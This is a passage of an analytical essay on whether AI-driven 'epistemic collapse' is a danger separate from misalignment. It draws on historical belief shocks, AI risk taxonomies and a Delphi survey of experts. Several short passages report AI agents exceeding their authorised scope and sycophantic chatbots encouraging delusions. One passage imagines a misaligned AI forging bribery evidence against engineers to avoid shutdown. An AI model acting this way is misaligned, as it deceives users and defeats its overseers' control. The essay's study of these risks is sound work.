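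When these systems work, they are examples of aligned AI helping people reason, as MacAskill and Moorhouse hoped. Grok's mistakes may come from simple incompetence, whereas a slant a developer added on purpose would be a separate problem from misalignment. Regularly comparing a system's answers with those of rival systems and human fact-checkers could help expose such a slant.

### Agents outside their authorised scope

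The field evidence for technical misalignment is more direct. In 2026 several AI laboratories disclosed that their agents had exceeded their authorised scope. A developer that sets a clear limit can usually tell whether an agent has crossed it, and a single confirmed case is enough to show that agents can do so. The implications for the risk of AI takeover are more open to dispute. Christiano thinks one of the cases closely resembled an attempted takeover, but someone could reject that comparison and still accept that the agents had exceeded their authority.

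One confirmed case of a chatbot encouraging a delusion shows that chatbots can do so, but it is much weaker evidence about epistemic collapse, which is a condition of a whole society.

### From individual harm to a society's standards

A psychiatrist can call a belief a delusion partly because the patient's friends, other doctors and, if necessary, a court would agree that it is false. If 560,000 people each had a delusion about a different imagined plot, the harm would be terrible, but society could still keep its shared ways of deciding what was true. Conversely, the dispute over the malaria mosquito could split a country even if nobody were deluded and no AI lied.

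To detect epistemic collapse, researchers would have to track how factual disputes are settled, as well as count delusional users. Each year they could choose a hundred disputes, on subjects such as vaccine safety and election results, and ask both sides in advance whose finding they would accept. After the finding came out, they could check whether the two sides had moved closer together. Suppose most people on both sides accepted the finding in 70 of the disputes in the first year, but in only 30 of a comparable set five years later. That would be strong evidence that the society was losing its shared standards, even if the number of delusional users had fallen.

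Evidence of epistemic decline wouldn't show that AI had caused it. Researchers could compare places that adopted AI assistants at different times, and regularly ask the same questions of the assistants that different groups prefer. These tests would need to include users' stored histories, because OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases.

X displays a note on a post only if contributors who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. In Wack and Warren's sample, 4,565 of the questioned posts had at least one note, and 968 of these, or 21%, had a note that X displayed. We can learn little from this share alone, because X may not display a note if too few people rate it. But if the share fell steadily for several years while the number of ratings and the scoring rules stayed the same, people with opposing views might be agreeing less about what counts as evidence.

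## How societies took earlier shocks to belief

One claim behind the case for epistemic collapse is that people can't adjust when deep beliefs change quickly. We can test this against history, which includes societies that had to give up beliefs they regarded as fundamental. The historical record covers whole societies over decades, while studies of deployed AI cover a few years and mostly measure individuals. Historical evidence is limited, though, because we can't observe what would have happened without the printing press, for example, and people remember the dramatic cases best.

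Norman's argument in *Thoughts on Epistemic Collapse* is partly biological. He says that human brains have hardly changed in 200,000 years and can't cope with the pace of an intelligence explosion. He also suggests studying how some societies moved from religious to secular worldviews without breaking apart. People in those societies had the same brains, so biology alone can't determine whether a society holds together when its beliefs change.

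### Lag, shock and adaptation

The sociologist William Ogburn gave the best-known account of slow adjustment in his 1922 book *Social Change*. He argued that a society's tools and machines usually change before the laws, customs and beliefs that have to adapt to them, and he called the delay "cultural lag". One of his main examples was industrial accidents. By about 1870 machines in American factories were maiming large numbers of workers, but the law made it hard for them to get compensation, and most states didn't change this until after 1910.

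Critics asked how anyone could measure such a lag, since that requires deciding what the right adjustment would have been. An employer in 1890 might have said the law was fine as it was. In 1957 Ogburn restated the theory so that technology no longer had to move first. The theory is still a useful description, but it doesn't predict how long a lag will last or how much harm it will do.

Alvin Toffler applied a similar idea to the individual mind in *Future Shock* (1970). He thought that too much change in too short a time made people disoriented and even ill. Some of his evidence came from the psychiatrists Thomas Holmes and Richard Rahe, who scored life events, welcome or not, by how much readjustment they required. The death of a spouse scored 100 and marriage 50. When Rahe followed more than 2,600 sailors in the US Navy, those with higher scores fell ill more often at sea, but the correlation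 was only about 0.12, which means the scores accounted for little more than 1% of the variation in illness.

Later researchers counted good and bad events separately, and in 1975 Amiram Vinokur and Melvin Selzer reported that distress was associated with undesirable events rather than with change as such. This counts against Toffler's theory and is mildly encouraging about an intelligence explosion. People might cope quite well with a decade of new cures but badly with a decade of lost jobs and status, even if both brought the same amount of change.

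*The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025) takes the opposite view to Toffler's. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expects progress to keep accelerating and people to remain "capable of adapting to almost anything". He points out that most people got used to ChatGPT after an initial shock. He says exponential progress always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, so living through it will probably feel "impressive but manageable". He does expect some very hard parts, such as whole classes of jobs disappearing.

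Zvi replies in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that people, because they are busy, have found ways to mostly ignore AI rather than getting used to it. If he is right, the calm of 2025 is weak evidence of how people will behave once they can't ignore it.

Altman's historical example, the change in jobs after the industrial revolution, went less smoothly than he implies. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that between 1780 and 1840 British output per worker rose by 46% and real wages by only 12%, so workers waited two generations for much of the benefit. Learning a new trade is also different from finding out that one's religion is mistaken or deciding which experts to believe, so the example supports Altman on tools and work but has little bearing on belief.

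### Evolution and life on other worlds

Evolution is a better test, because it contradicted what most people believed about where they came from. Norman writes, without giving a source, that only about 41% of humanity accepts it, more than a century after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. The figure matches a 2011 Ipsos poll for Reuters of nearly 19,000 adults in 24 countries, in which 41% called themselves evolutionists, 28% called themselves creationists, and 31% said they didn't know what to believe.

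The 41% is not a sound measure of how much of the world accepts evolution. If it comes from that poll, it describes people who answered online in 24 countries, and more of the remaining 59% were unsure than opposed. When the Pew Research Center asked people in 20 places in 2019 and 2020 whether humans and other living things had evolved over time, a median of 74% said they had. Neither poll represents humanity, and the wording of the question can change the result a great deal. In an American experiment that Pew ran in 2018, 31% said humans had always existed in their present form when the question came in two steps, but only 18% did when a single question also let them say that God had guided evolution.

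Norman is right that acceptance has been slow in some countries. Gallup found that 44% of Americans in 1982 thought God had created humans in their present form within the last 10,000 years or so, and 37% still thought so in 2024.

Scientists changed their minds much faster. The philosopher David Hull and two colleagues studied British scientists of Darwin's time and found that about three-quarters had accepted evolution by 1869, ten years after *On the Origin of Species* was published. Age explained less than a tenth of the differences between them, so the theory's acceptance didn't depend on older opponents dying.

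The public's slowness to accept evolution did little practical damage. Americans have disagreed about the origin of humanity for more than 150 years, but their institutions can still decide what schools may teach. In 2004 the school board of Dover, Pennsylvania, required teachers to tell pupils about "intelligent design" as an alternative to Darwin's theory. Parents sued, and in 2005, after weeks of expert testimony, a federal judge ruled that intelligent design wasn't science. Voters had by then replaced most of the board, and the new members didn't appeal.

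Psychologists have also tried to predict how people would react to the discovery of alien life. In *How Will We React to the Discovery of Extraterrestrial Life?* (2018), Jung Yul Kwon and colleagues used software to count emotional words in news coverage of past claims, such as the 1996 announcement of possible fossil microbes in a Martian meteorite. They then asked about 500 Americans how they and the rest of humanity would react to the discovery of alien microbes. About 250 others responded to a real article, either about the meteorite or about synthetic life made in a laboratory. Positive words outnumbered negative ones in the news coverage and in both groups' responses.

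These results are reassuring about finding microbes, a discovery that would require nothing of anyone. But writing a cheerful paragraph for an online survey takes little effort, and no churches or political parties were telling the participants what the discovery meant. We can't infer much from the results about how people would react to intelligent aliens, or to strong evidence that AI systems were conscious and that their owners had been mistreating them.

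### Printing and the witch trials

Europeans believed in witches for centuries before they began to hunt them on a large scale, and medieval authorities were fairly tolerant of people suspected of magic. In the fifteenth century some theologians and inquisitors developed a more frightening theory, that witches belonged to a satanic conspiracy against Christian society. Heinrich Kramer, a Dominican friar, turned this theory into a handbook, the *Malleus Maleficarum*, first printed in 1487. In it he told magistrates how to find, interrogate and convict witches, and he approved of torture and hearsay. Between 1450 and 1750 courts across Europe prosecuted about 90,000 people for witchcraft and executed about 45,000.

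Records from 553 cities in and around the Holy Roman Empire suggest that printing helped the persecution to spread. About a quarter of these cities held at least one trial. The odds of a city holding its first trial were about 30% higher after a decade with nearly three editions of the *Malleus* than after an average decade, which had one. Distance from the press made no detectable difference, perhaps because books travel. Cities were also more likely to start holding trials if they had trade links with well-connected cities or if others nearby had recently held trials. Unusual weather in the growing season, which historians have often blamed, had no detectable effect in these cities.

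The link with printing is only a correlation. Printers may have been meeting existing demand, although only five of the nine cities that printed the *Malleus* held any trials. Nobody knows how many copies each edition had or where they went. Local institutions mattered too. The odds of a first trial were 82% lower in Hanseatic League cities, which were run largely by merchants.

The big witch hunts at Trier, Würzburg and Bamberg began roughly a century or more after Kramer's book came out, so they don't look like the reaction of a society overwhelmed by sudden novelty. Educated men read the book, watched what the courts in neighbouring towns did, and gradually came to believe a falsehood. The book carried a papal bull and the approval of a university's theologians, and both Catholics and Protestants took up its theory.

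During the witch trials, courts, universities and churches shared a way of deciding who was a witch, and they used it to kill innocent people. Because they shared this method, the trials were not an epistemic collapse. Less trust in these institutions might have saved lives in Trier in the 1580s, since shared trust in an authority protects people only if the authority has some way of finding out that it is wrong.

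### Radio in the Rwandan genocide

In April 1994 attackers shot down the plane of Rwanda's president, Juvénal Habyarimana. Extremists from the Hutu majority seized the government and organised the killing of the Tutsi minority, at least 500,000 of whom died by July. The radio station RTLM, which Hutu hardliners had founded the year before, called Tutsis cockroaches and urged listeners to kill them. Many writers have described radio as a main cause of the genocide.

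Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, tried to measure the effect of the radio station RTLM. Rwanda's hills block radio signals in a pattern that probably has little to do with other causes of violence, so he compared villages with good and bad reception, using later prosecutions to count participants. He attributes about 51,000 perpetrators, or 9.9% of the total, to the station. For militias the share was 29%, and most of that effect came through neighbouring villages, which suggests that the broadcasts won over some militia members, who then drew in others elsewhere. The station's effect was weaker where more Hutu heads of household had been to primary school. If deaths were proportional to prosecutions, RTLM caused about 50,000 deaths, but Yanagizawa-Drott calls that assumption speculative.

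Other researchers doubt the estimate. Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, objects that reception is a poor guide to who was listening. Rwandans often listened in groups, and one militia member spent his mornings on the roof of his shop with a radio, then climbed down to tell people what he had heard. When Danning removed radio reception from Yanagizawa-Drott's model, the model predicted the level of violence in each area about as well as before. Danning's own summary, FIRE's *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that ‘hate speech’ causes violence*, accepts that this doesn't prove the broadcasts had no effect. A poor measure of listening could also hide an effect that was real. (FIRE is the American free-speech group he worked for.)

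Nyseth Nzitatira, Billing and Edgerton make the most direct challenge in *How Radio Affects Violent Conflict* (2024), using new data that they consider more accurate. They found that violence was more likely to begin immediately in areas with RTLM coverage, but they found no significant link between coverage and how many people took part. They think the broadcasts helped assemble the small groups that started the killing.

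This fits what perpetrators said. Straus's *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects* reports a survey of 210 convicted men and women in 15 prisons. Of the 176 who answered the question about radio, about 85% said it had not led them to take part. Most had joined after an official or a group of violent men approached them in person. Most of the killing took place in April, while the most inflammatory broadcasts that survive date from mid-May onwards. Convicts may lie and the broadcast transcripts are incomplete, so Straus doesn't dismiss radio entirely. He found that the minority who blamed it tended to have committed more violence, and he calls its effect marginal but real. He kept this view in a later chapter, *Rethinking Rwanda's "Radio Machete"* (2019).

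These findings suggest that radio helped the killing start sooner and strengthened the people who organised it. They give less support to the idea that a tenth of the killers took part because of it. Even on the highest estimate, about 90% of the participation would have happened without RTLM. The station also told listeners, truthfully, that the government wanted Tutsis dead and would not punish anyone for killing them. A man who believed none of the propaganda about a Tutsi plot could still act on that information.

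### Conspiracy belief during Covid

Society learned a great deal during Covid, although Norman says the pandemic led to an explosion of conspiracy theories instead of collective learning. Scientists produced effective vaccines within a year, and about four in five Americans eventually had at least one dose. The harm that false beliefs did among the rest needs to be measured.

In a 2021 study, Sahil Loomba and colleagues showed people in Britain and the United States false claims about Covid-19 vaccines. The share who would definitely accept a vaccine fell by about six percentage points in each country, compared with a control group that saw factual information. But few people in ordinary life read a selection of false claims in one sitting. In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand combined experiments with data on what Facebook users saw in early 2021. They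 estimated that posts flagged as false by fact-checkers lowered Americans' intention to get vaccinated by only 0.05 percentage points per user, while unflagged posts that raised doubts lowered it by about 2.3 points.

Many of the unflagged posts were accurate news. One of the most widely seen was a newspaper headline about a healthy doctor who had died two weeks after his vaccination, which was true but gave no information on whether the vaccine had killed him. True but misleading posts did more harm than outright falsehoods because far more people saw them. Similarly, chatbots in the experiments promoted conspiracy theories with mostly accurate claims.

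Estimates of deaths are less certain. A panel of the Council of Canadian Academies estimated that misinformation caused at least 2,800 deaths in Canada between March and November 2021. The panel assumed that people who called the pandemic a hoax or an exaggeration would otherwise have accepted the vaccine when it was offered, but some of them might have refused it anyway.

In Florida and Ohio, Jacob Wallace and colleagues linked death records to voters' party registration. They found almost no gap in excess death rates between Republicans and Democrats before vaccines were available to all adults, but afterward the rate was 43% higher among Republicans. Party isn't the same as conspiracy belief, and the two groups differed in other ways, but the timing suggests that differences in vaccination caused the gap. So mistrust probably led to thousands of deaths in some rich countries, and perhaps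 many more in the United States. It was a risk factor because it made people more vulnerable to a virus that was already spreading.

### Whether naming an enemy makes the difference

These cases suggest that beliefs lead to killing when they name an enemy, such as a supposed witch or Tutsi conspirator. When people learned strange truths about the cosmos, they absorbed or ignored them, and nobody died. If this pattern holds, MacAskill and Moorhouse's fear of viral ideologies deserves more attention than Norman's fear that superintelligence will overturn our ideas about causality or logic.

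The pattern has exceptions in both directions. Evolution is a truth about nature and does not imply that any group is an enemy, but some people who accepted it treated the "unfit" as one and concluded that they should not have children. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under eugenic laws.

Some beliefs cause deaths without turning people against an enemy. Around 2000, President Thabo Mbeki of South Africa doubted that HIV caused AIDS, and his government delayed the use of drugs already known to work. Pride Chigwedere and colleagues at Harvard estimated in 2008 that more than 330,000 people had died as a result. The mistake was deadly because the people who made it controlled the supply of medicine.

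How dangerous a belief is seems to depend more on what it leads people to do, and on how much power they have over others, than on how strange it is or whether it names an enemy. In an intelligence explosion, new physics might therefore cause less trouble than startling claims about medicine, weapons or the moral status of AI that governments would have to act on. But this rule fits a handful of famous cases partly because it was drawn from them, and we can't use it to estimate how often a shock to belief turns deadly.

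### Where the comparison with AI fails

All of these changes except those in Rwanda and during Covid took decades or longer. Some of the adjustment probably happened because the young replaced the old, and AI can't speed that up. If people spend about 60 years as adults, roughly one adult in 60 is replaced each year. A belief that only new adults accepted would reach

10 / 60 ≈ 17%

of the adult population after ten years, and all of it after sixty. If a century's discoveries arrived in a decade, most people would therefore have to change their own minds or rely on somebody who had. Darwin's scientific contemporaries did change theirs in time. They were experts dealing with one new theory in their own field, however, and had little else to revise.

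An intelligence explosion would bring many shocks together, and the history of combined shocks is more worrying. The witch trials coincided with the Reformation and its wars, and the Rwandan genocide with a civil war and the murder of a president. Perhaps the closest case to an epistemic collapse was in southern Africa in 1856 and 1857. The Xhosa had lost land in a series of wars with the British, and a lung disease was killing their cattle. A girl called Nongqawuse reported a message from the spirits that if the people killed all their cattle and destroyed their grain, the dead would rise and new herds would appear.

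The Xhosa divided into believers and unbelievers, sometimes within one family, and had no authority whose verdict both sides would accept. When the promised day came and nothing happened, many believers blamed the people who had kept their cattle. The historian Jeff Peires estimates that the Xhosa killed about 400,000 cattle and that about 40,000 people starved. The British governor, George Grey, used the famine to take land and recruit labour. Far fewer people might have listened to the prophecy without the earlier wars and the cattle disease.

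AI could also help people adjust, which sets it apart from most earlier shocks. Even radio has done both harm and good. *The Reach of Radio* evaluated broadcasts that urged fighters of the Lord's Resistance Army in central Africa to desert, using variation in reception caused by terrain, as Yanagizawa-Drott had. It found that the broadcasts increased desertions and reduced deaths. An AI could do more than a radio station because it can answer a listener's questions.

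But people have to be willing to use an AI's help. In 1631 a German Jesuit, Friedrich Spee, anonymously published a book arguing that torture would make almost anyone confess to witchcraft, so the confessions proved nothing. An AI in 1487 could have given a magistrate the same argument. Spee's book persuaded some rulers, yet German courts were still trying people for witchcraft more than a century later.

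## Where risk lists and expert surveys place it

Researchers, governments and AI companies have drawn up dozens of lists of AI risks. Several of the best-known put damage to public reasoning and misaligned AI under different headings. The compilers separated the two for different reasons, some of which have little to do with what causes each risk, so the headings don't by themselves show that epistemic collapse is a separate danger.

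### Lists that sort risks by cause

In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) sort risks by who or what is mainly responsible for the harm. They count a terrorist using AI to design a virus as misuse, and an AI system pursuing goals that conflict with what people intended as misalignment. They call a risk systemic if the harm comes from the way AI fits into society and nobody in particular meant it to happen. Their systemic group includes mass unemployment, the concentration of power, and "epistemic erosion", by which they mean that AI-generated content makes it increasingly hard to tell truth from fiction.

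Grey and Segerie say that systemic risks don't require any single AI system to behave badly. Epistemic erosion could therefore happen even with technically aligned AI. But they don't claim that their categories are sharply separate. They chose them partly to show where people could intervene, and they expect most real risks to have several causes at once.

They also sort risks by severity, and call a risk catastrophic if it affects about a tenth of the world's population but humanity could still recover. One of their examples is AI propaganda that divides people so deeply over what is real that democratic institutions fail. They therefore count something like epistemic collapse as a catastrophe, but their definition doesn't require any deaths.

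The International AI Safety Report 2026, which Yoshua Bengio chaired, has a similar three-part structure but divides the subject differently. It covers influence and manipulation under malicious use, loss of control under malfunctions, and human autonomy under systemic risks, where it includes early evidence that relying on AI can weaken critical thinking. Damage to people's reasoning therefore appears in two of the three parts, and misaligned AI mainly in the other. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) also has separate categories for "control", which includes misalignment and rogue AI, and "democracy", which includes the erosion of democratic processes. It describes its categories as distinct but interconnected.

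Amodei's January 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology" discusses five groups of dangers: AI systems acting on their own aims, misuse for destruction, misuse for seizing power, economic disruption, and indirect effects. Public reasoning comes up in at least two of them. Under seizing power, he worries that a government could win people over to its ideology with AI that gets to know them over many years. Under indirect effects, he asks what could still go wrong if people have dealt with the other four dangers and are getting a century of progress in a decade. For example, AI might invent a religion and convert millions of people, or watch people constantly and tell them what to do and say.

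Of the lists here, Amodei's comes closest to Norman's fear, because he starts from rapid progress and assumes that the problem of misaligned AI has been solved. But one remedy he suggests is to build models that have their users' long-term interests at heart, which he thinks takes more than preventing a takeover. In effect, he treats some of the danger as a failure of broad alignment.

### A list that sorts risks by subject

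The MIT AI Risk Repository is a database of risks that Peter Slattery and colleagues collected from other people's lists. According to Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, it draws on 74 earlier frameworks and 1,725 risks, which it sorts into seven domains and 24 narrower categories. Four of the categories matter most here:

- *False or misleading information* covers AI that inadvertently produces or spreads falsehoods.
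- *Loss of consensus reality* covers personalised AI misinformation that leaves people seeing only what fits their existing beliefs.
- *Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale* covers people who use AI to manipulate politics or public opinion.
- *AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values* covers misaligned AI.

Misaligned AI is in the domain of system safety and failures. The first two categories are in the misinformation domain, and the third is in the malicious use domain. Slattery and colleagues assigned each risk to the category that fitted it best, though they knew it might also fit others.

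Epistemic collapse isn't quite the same as "false information" or "loss of consensus reality". The AI in the painkiller example lost people's trust by telling the truth, and the advisers in the malaria mosquito dispute didn't lie either. These cases don't clearly fit any of the 24 categories. The closest may be "governance failure", which covers rules and oversight that can't keep pace with AI.

The category for misaligned AI is also broader than technical misalignment. It includes systems that act against ethical standards or human values, so a partisan adviser arguably belongs there even if it does exactly what its developer and users want. Another category, "dangerous capabilities", includes deception and persuasion, whether the harm comes from malicious users, misaligned AI or an accident.

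A separate entry in a list therefore doesn't prove a separate cause. The entries include both possible causes of harm, such as misaligned AI, and kinds of harm, such as loss of consensus reality. For example, a misaligned system might try to avoid being shut down by filling the internet with forged evidence that the engineers who want to stop it are taking bribes, leaving people unsure whom to believe. That event would fit under misaligned AI, dangerous capabilities and loss of consensus reality, but preventing the misalignment would have prevented it.

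### Legal and company thresholds

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they are following the EU's AI law. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* notes that the code names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Loss of control includes misaligned AI. Harmful manipulation means helping someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers, for example through personalised deception. Developers who sign the code must assess all four risks and look for other systemic risks.

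Google DeepMind added a threshold for manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. A model reaches this threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in ways likely to cause severe harm. Google DeepMind classes this as misuse and deals with misalignment separately.

OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Persuasion had been one of the four categories in the first version, published in December 2023. The company said it would instead deal with persuasion through its model spec, its rules against political campaigning and its investigations of misuse. Under the revised framework, OpenAI tracks a capability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It defines severe harm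 as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

A slow loss of public trust would have trouble meeting these conditions because it is hard to measure, it isn't immediate, and nobody knows whether people could reverse it. Persuasion's removal therefore shows that it didn't fit OpenAI's idea of a catastrophic capability, though it could still do a great deal of harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise included only weapons, cyber threats and autonomous behaviour in what it described as the current consensus. The same paper reports that a Chinese classification makes "cognitive risks" a separate category among the dangers of using AI, which it distinguishes from the dangers inherent in models, data and systems.

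The European and American thresholds mostly concern what a single model can do. This makes sense for developers, who can test how persuasive a model is before releasing it. But one mosquito adviser could pass such a test even if it and its rival together split the country. If a hundred assistants each flatter their users slightly, perhaps none would cross a threshold, but their combined effect on public debate could be large.

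### Three rounds with 272 experts

Risk lists don't show how likely each risk is, so Saeri and colleagues asked experts to estimate this in a Delphi study, where experts answer the same questions in several rounds. Between rounds, they read one another's anonymous answers and reasons, and can change their own answers. Saeri and colleagues recruited 272 experts on AI risk from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

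The questions covered the five years to September 2030. For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Harm counted as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths or a financial loss of over $100 billion. The experts answered once assuming that governments and organisations would add no new protections against AI risks, and once assuming that they would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts.

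| Risk | Chance of catastrophe without new protections | With pragmatic protections |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |
| Loss of consensus reality | plotted in a chart, not stated in the text | 5% to 10% |

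The ranges in the last two rows follow from the study's findings that all 24 risks stayed above 5% with protections, but only five stayed above 10%. Those five were dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, inequality and unemployment, and environmental harm.

The experts ranked false information among the five most severe risks if no new protections are added. The ranking used the average level of harm, which can be high even if catastrophe is unlikely. For example, a risk equally likely to cause level 3 or level 4 harm averages 3.5, while a risk with a 20% chance of level 5 harm and an 80% chance of level 3 harm averages 3.4. The experts gave false information a higher average severity than misaligned AI pursuing its own goals, even though they thought the latter was more likely to cause a catastrophe.

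The ranking was also very close. False information scored 3.44 out of 5, and the three risks tied at the top scored 3.49. The estimated 12.8% chance of catastrophe from false information has a 95% confidence interval of 8.9% to 18.1%, which includes the estimate for misaligned AI. Partly different groups of experts made the estimates, because each expert rated only the subjects they knew about. Of the 272 experts, 71 claimed expertise in false information, 112 in loss of consensus reality, and 125 in AI pursuing its own goals.

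Protections brought false information below 10%, but this does not show that it is easier to deal with than power centralisation. False information needed to fall by only about three percentage points to get below 10%, while power centralisation fell by seven and stayed above it. Saeri and colleagues warn that a risk with a higher starting figure has more room to fall, and that experts may have imagined quite different protections.

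They also asked every expert to choose up to three risks that worried them most. Loss of consensus reality was one of the most common choices, at 21.6%, level with dangerous capabilities. If every expert had chosen three risks and the choices had been spread evenly over all 24, each risk would have got 12.5%. Many experts therefore regard the loss of shared reality as a serious danger in the near future. But it was already a separate item on the list they chose from, and nobody asked them whether it would remain a danger if AI were aligned.

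### What the panel counted as a catastrophe

A financial loss of $100 billion is less than a thousandth of the world's annual output. A bad series of AI-assisted frauds might cost that much over five years without bringing any society near collapse. MIT FutureTech, the research group that led the study, made the threshold easier to reach by telling experts to use the highest level that applied when a risk could cause several kinds of harm. A risk that killed nobody could therefore be rated catastrophic if it cost enough money.

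PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* reports that the panel gave environmental harm a 17% chance of catastrophe without new protections, about the same as AI pursuing its own goals. The figures are similar because the study's top category, "catastrophic", included both $100 billion in environmental damage and human extinction.

The scale also makes it hard to tell whether experts expected epistemic collapse to cause deaths, because its examples of catastrophic harm include a "global breakdown of truth and trust", in which people can't discern facts. An expert who thought such a breakdown had an 8% chance of happening by 2030, and would kill nobody, should still have answered at least 8% for loss of consensus reality. Another expert might have given the same answer because she expected false beliefs to start a war. The study's results don't distinguish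 between these views, so they provide little evidence on whether epistemic collapse would be a catastrophe by itself or a risk factor for others.

Written comments in Saeri and colleagues show that some experts had the risk factor in mind. One pointed to the war in Ukraine, trade wars and the deaths that followed from disagreements about Covid. The same expert argued that markets, democracies and international law depend on a shared reality, and that without it people would lose their means of coordinating to prevent much larger disasters.

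Other comments show that experts interpreted the questions differently. The study defined false information as something AI spreads inadvertently, but one expert based an estimate on deliberate fraud, noting that scams in Australia already cost around $10 billion a year. Another wrote about governments that use falsehoods to stay in power. A third thought the danger was limited because people already hear plenty of misinformation from television and other sources and know little to begin with.

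The expert who mentioned scams also seemed to be counting all the money that criminals steal, including what they would have stolen without AI. Another panel member, commenting on a different risk, asked whether to count the total harm or only the part that AI added. The choice matters a great deal for false beliefs, which led people to start wars and refuse vaccines long before chatbots existed.

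The averages also hide disagreement. Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophic outcomes were, and that misaligned AI was among the more disputed risks. Some experts thought current systems couldn't have goals of their own, while others feared very rapid disaster. An average of 17%, for example, could come from a panel in which half the experts said 1% and the other half said 33%.

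Finally, the estimates for the 24 risks can't simply be combined. Experts gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe without new protections. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

1 − 0.9^18 ≈ 85%

but if all 18 described the same event, it would be 10%. The risks clearly overlap. A forged video that started a civil war could count as false information, loss of consensus reality, and disinformation, all at once. Saeri and colleagues warn against inferring a high overall probability, and note that links such as the one between disinformation and distrust of institutions don't fit well into separate categories.

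### Who should deal with it

For nearly all 24 risks, the experts on the panel thought that the developers of general-purpose AI and governments should do the most to prevent harm. This might suggest that the same groups could deal with both misaligned AI and epistemic collapse, though not necessarily with the same methods.

Some panel members disagreed with the majority about loss of consensus reality. One held the companies that offer AI in their products mainly responsible, because they choose what users see first, how to rank it and whom to target. Another thought the rest of the panel overestimated what developers could do about the problem in their models, and wanted more effort from users, communities and educators. Each view comes from only one panel member, but most of Forethought's tools for better reasoning would need the same kind of wider cooperation.

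The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the Delphi study for general readers, likewise notes that guardrails on AI models may not be enough for problems caused by competition between companies or the replacement of human labour. It suggests competition policy and protections for workers. However, the panel was not asked which measures would work or what they would cost, so its answers can't show how much of the danger alignment research would remove.

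### Other surveys

In a 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, 2,778 published AI researchers rated how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information, for example through deepfakes, ranked highest, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. But people can be extremely concerned about a moderate harm because it is almost certain to happen, so this result doesn't show that the researchers expected a catastrophe. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad was about 5%, and that question didn't separate epistemic causes from others.

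The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* ranked dangers of all kinds by severity, without giving probabilities, using a survey of more than 1,300 experts from business, government, universities and elsewhere. Misinformation and disinformation came second for the next two years and fourth for the next ten, above "adverse outcomes of AI technologies", which came thirtieth and fifth respectively. But the misinformation entry includes lies that people spread without AI, and the AI entry covers far more than misaligned systems.

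Saeri and colleagues report that forecasting tournaments put the probability of a comparable AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%, but the catastrophe has to kill around 800 million people, compared with a million in the Delphi study. The Delphi study's lower threshold explains part of the gap between the estimates. The choice of participants may explain some of the rest, since specialists in a danger often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting do. Specialists who agree to answer a survey on AI risk may also be more worried than their colleagues. The forecasters' estimates have a limitation too, because nobody can have a track record on intelligence explosions.

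### Five years and an intelligence explosion

None of the estimates in the Delphi study assumes that an intelligence explosion takes place. Each expert had to allow for the chance that one would begin before September 2030 and for the chance that it wouldn't. To show what this does to the results, suppose that an explosion has a 20% chance of happening in that period. Let *a* be the chance of a catastrophe from false information if it happens, and *b* the chance if it doesn't. The panel's estimate then gives

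0.128 = 0.2*a* + 0.8*b*

If *b* is 5%, *a* has to be 44%, but if *b* is 12%, *a* is only 16%. Someone could therefore give the panel's answer whether they think an explosion would be disastrous for public reasoning or would make little difference to it. For the same reason, the 12.8% doesn't contradict Norman's 70%, which assumes an explosion and has no threshold of deaths or money.

The five-year limit may also make epistemic collapse look less dangerous than misaligned AI only because it is slower. If an explosion began in 2029, people might lose their shared standards of evidence by 2031, and the failed response to a pandemic might come in 2035. That catastrophe would fall outside the period even if its cause fell inside it, while a fast takeover could be over before the deadline.

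The panel also finished its work in November 2025, a year before Anthropic announced that AI-assisted research had met its threshold for doubling the pace of progress. Some members might now think an intelligence explosion is more likely. In a more useful survey, experts would assume that an intelligence explosion had begun and that every AI system did what its developers intended. They could then estimate the chance that most people would lose any shared way of settling factual disputes and, separately, the chance that this loss would lead to a million deaths within twenty years.
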